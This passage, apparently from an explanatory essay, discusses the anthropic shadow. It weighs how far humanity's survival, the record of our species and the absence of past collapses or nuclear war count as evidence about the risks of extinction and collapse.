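In the second row, 47% of people (900 out of every 1,900) live after the danger if the worlds are safe, compared with 9% (100 out of every 1,100) if they are dangerous. Philosophers call this reasoning the self-sampling assumption. The third row adds the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence that many people exist.

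Survival is completely uninformative only in the last row. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which defends the anthropic shadow, supports an assumption similar to that row's by arguing that people qualified to consider the question appeared only about 50 years ago, so there are no earlier observers to compare ourselves with. *Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that this choice of group is arbitrary, since one could just as well choose everyone who lives 4.5 billion years into a planet's history, or 100,000 years after their species began to use language.

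Researchers still disagree about how to choose the group. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the choice doesn't affect the main conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. Their method gives 84% in this example, but they leave a full theory of such groups for later work. Thomas avoids the problem by starting from the principle that people should match their confidence to the known chances, and expects this step to be controversial.

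Thomas has the stronger argument. The anthropic shadow has its full effect only if we compare ourselves with a very narrow group, and nobody has given a convincing reason to choose that group. If there is only one inhabited world, the shadow also requires the rule that fails so badly in the roulette game.

### Testing the record of our own species

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues based their upper bounds on natural extinction risk on the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. They also tested whether a selection effect could make these bounds too low. They added a second event to their model, the point at which a species becomes able to study its own past, and considered only species that reach it before dying out.

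In the simplest version, extinction happens at a constant rate μ and the second event at a constant rate θ. The bounds never rose by more than a factor of two, however slow the second event was. If extinction usually comes quickly, the few species that become observers in time must do so quickly too. Their average wait is

1/(μ + θ)

Suppose extinction takes 1,000 years on average and becoming an observer takes a million years. The few species that become observers before going extinct do so after only about 1,000 years, so they typically find that their past is short. Our past is long, which is still evidence against a high risk.

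The results were less robust when the timing of the second event was nearly fixed. If every species needed exactly 190,000 years to become an observer, every observer species would have survived at least that long. On this approach, only our last 10,000 years would count as evidence, and the 95% upper bound, 3/T, would rise from 0.0015% to 0.03% a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider fixed timing implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art or advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Science might therefore have arrived much earlier or later than it did. Thomas argues that even fixed timing would need no correction, because our ancestors' survival through those 190,000 years is evidence that the risk was low. The two approaches give similar bounds unless the timing was almost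 fixed.

The team also checked the bounds against species whose survival had little or no effect on whether we would exist. The highest estimate for mammals gives a typical species about a one in 560,000 chance of going extinct each year. Other human species typically lasted more than 600,000 years, and *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million. These figures are all consistent with a low natural risk.

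Ćirković and colleagues cite research suggesting that the eruption of Toba may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, which would make our survival look very lucky. But most of our close relatives, including most groups of apes, show no such drop in population at that time, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

### Most collapses leave witnesses

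Greeks lived among the ruins of the Mycenaean palaces, and millions of Maya live near the cities their ancestors left. Collapses like these leave descendants who can study them, which an extinction would not. But a collapse can reduce the number of people who later study the question, by killing their potential ancestors or by delaying science.

To apply the formula to collapse, let Q be the share of today's observers who would be missing if the collapse had happened. The underestimate is then at most a factor of 1/(1 − Q). The values of Q in this table are illustrative, except in the last row.

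| Past event | Observers missing today (Q) | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Regional collapse | 1% | 1.01 times |
| Worldwide collapse with a fast recovery | 25% | 1.3 times |
| Worldwide collapse with a slow recovery | 90% | 10 times |
| Extinction | 100% | No limit |

These are the largest errors that would occur if Ćirković and colleagues were right. If Thomas is right, none of the estimates needs correcting.

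For regional collapses, even the direction of the bias is unclear. The historian Walter Scheidel has argued that Europe industrialised partly because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire there. If so, the fall of Rome made it more likely that archaeologists would exist today to study it, and the record might lead us to slightly overestimate how often such collapses happen.

A worldwide collapse could have a larger effect by delaying science. Suppose everyone had gone back to hunting and gathering in AD 500, and recovery took 5,000 years, as Florian Jehn estimates. Nobody could be studying the collapse in 2026, but archaeologists around AD 5500 could, and they would find the ruins of Rome and Chang'an. If worldwide collapses were common and people usually recovered, many of those who ever studied the question would be living after one. We are not, which is some evidence that such collapses are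 uncommon.

A commenter in *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, makes a similar point about nuclear war. People could have survived one in many different histories, so we might expect to find ourselves in one of those. The commenter also gives the opposing argument, that a world without a nuclear war has far more people in it. If half of all worlds had a war that left only a tenth as many people, about 9% of people would live after a war, as in the volcano example. A large enough loss of population can therefore produce the same shadow as a risk of extinction.

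How much this matters depends on how many people would have survived. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* examines whether 62 years without a nuclear war should lower an estimate that the risk is 1% a year. Suppose the only alternative is 0.1% a year and we first thought the two equally likely. Sixty-two years without a nuclear war has a 54% chance at the higher risk and a 94% chance at the lower one, so the probability of the higher risk should fall from 50% to 36%. If survival were completely uninformative, the probability would stay at 50%.

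A commenter on *We live in the luckiest timeline* argues that a Cold War nuclear exchange would have reduced the world's population by at most about a quarter. If so, the probability of the higher risk would fall to 39% even if we compared ourselves only with people living today, and most of the evidence from those 62 years would remain.

The same reasoning applies to industry. Its survival for 250 years raises the probability that it is as durable as cities, rather than as short-lived as empires, from 50% to 69%. That figure could be as low as 62% if an earlier collapse of industry would have removed half of today's observers, and could be 50% if it would have removed all of them.

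Like human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse could never be in the past of people living in a technological civilisation. The absence of such a collapse from our own past is therefore subject to the same dispute as humanity's survival so far.

### Ruins that nobody has found

The anthropic shadow is separate from gaps in the archaeological record. Ćirković and colleagues say it adds to ordinary losses of evidence, such as the erosion of old craters. Archaeologists can reduce the gaps in their record by excavating more, and may yet find towns that belonged to a forgotten state. But no amount of excavation could show them a history in which nobody survived. Even if Thomas is right that the shadow needs no correction, lists of ancient states would still omit many short-lived ones.

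To avoid this distortion, researchers need records from places whose fate had little effect on whether anyone would be here to study them. The Americas before 1492 are a good example. If every city there had failed, people in Europe and Asia would still have existed and could later have found the ruins. In fact, cities existed somewhere in the Americas throughout at least the two thousand years before Columbus arrived.
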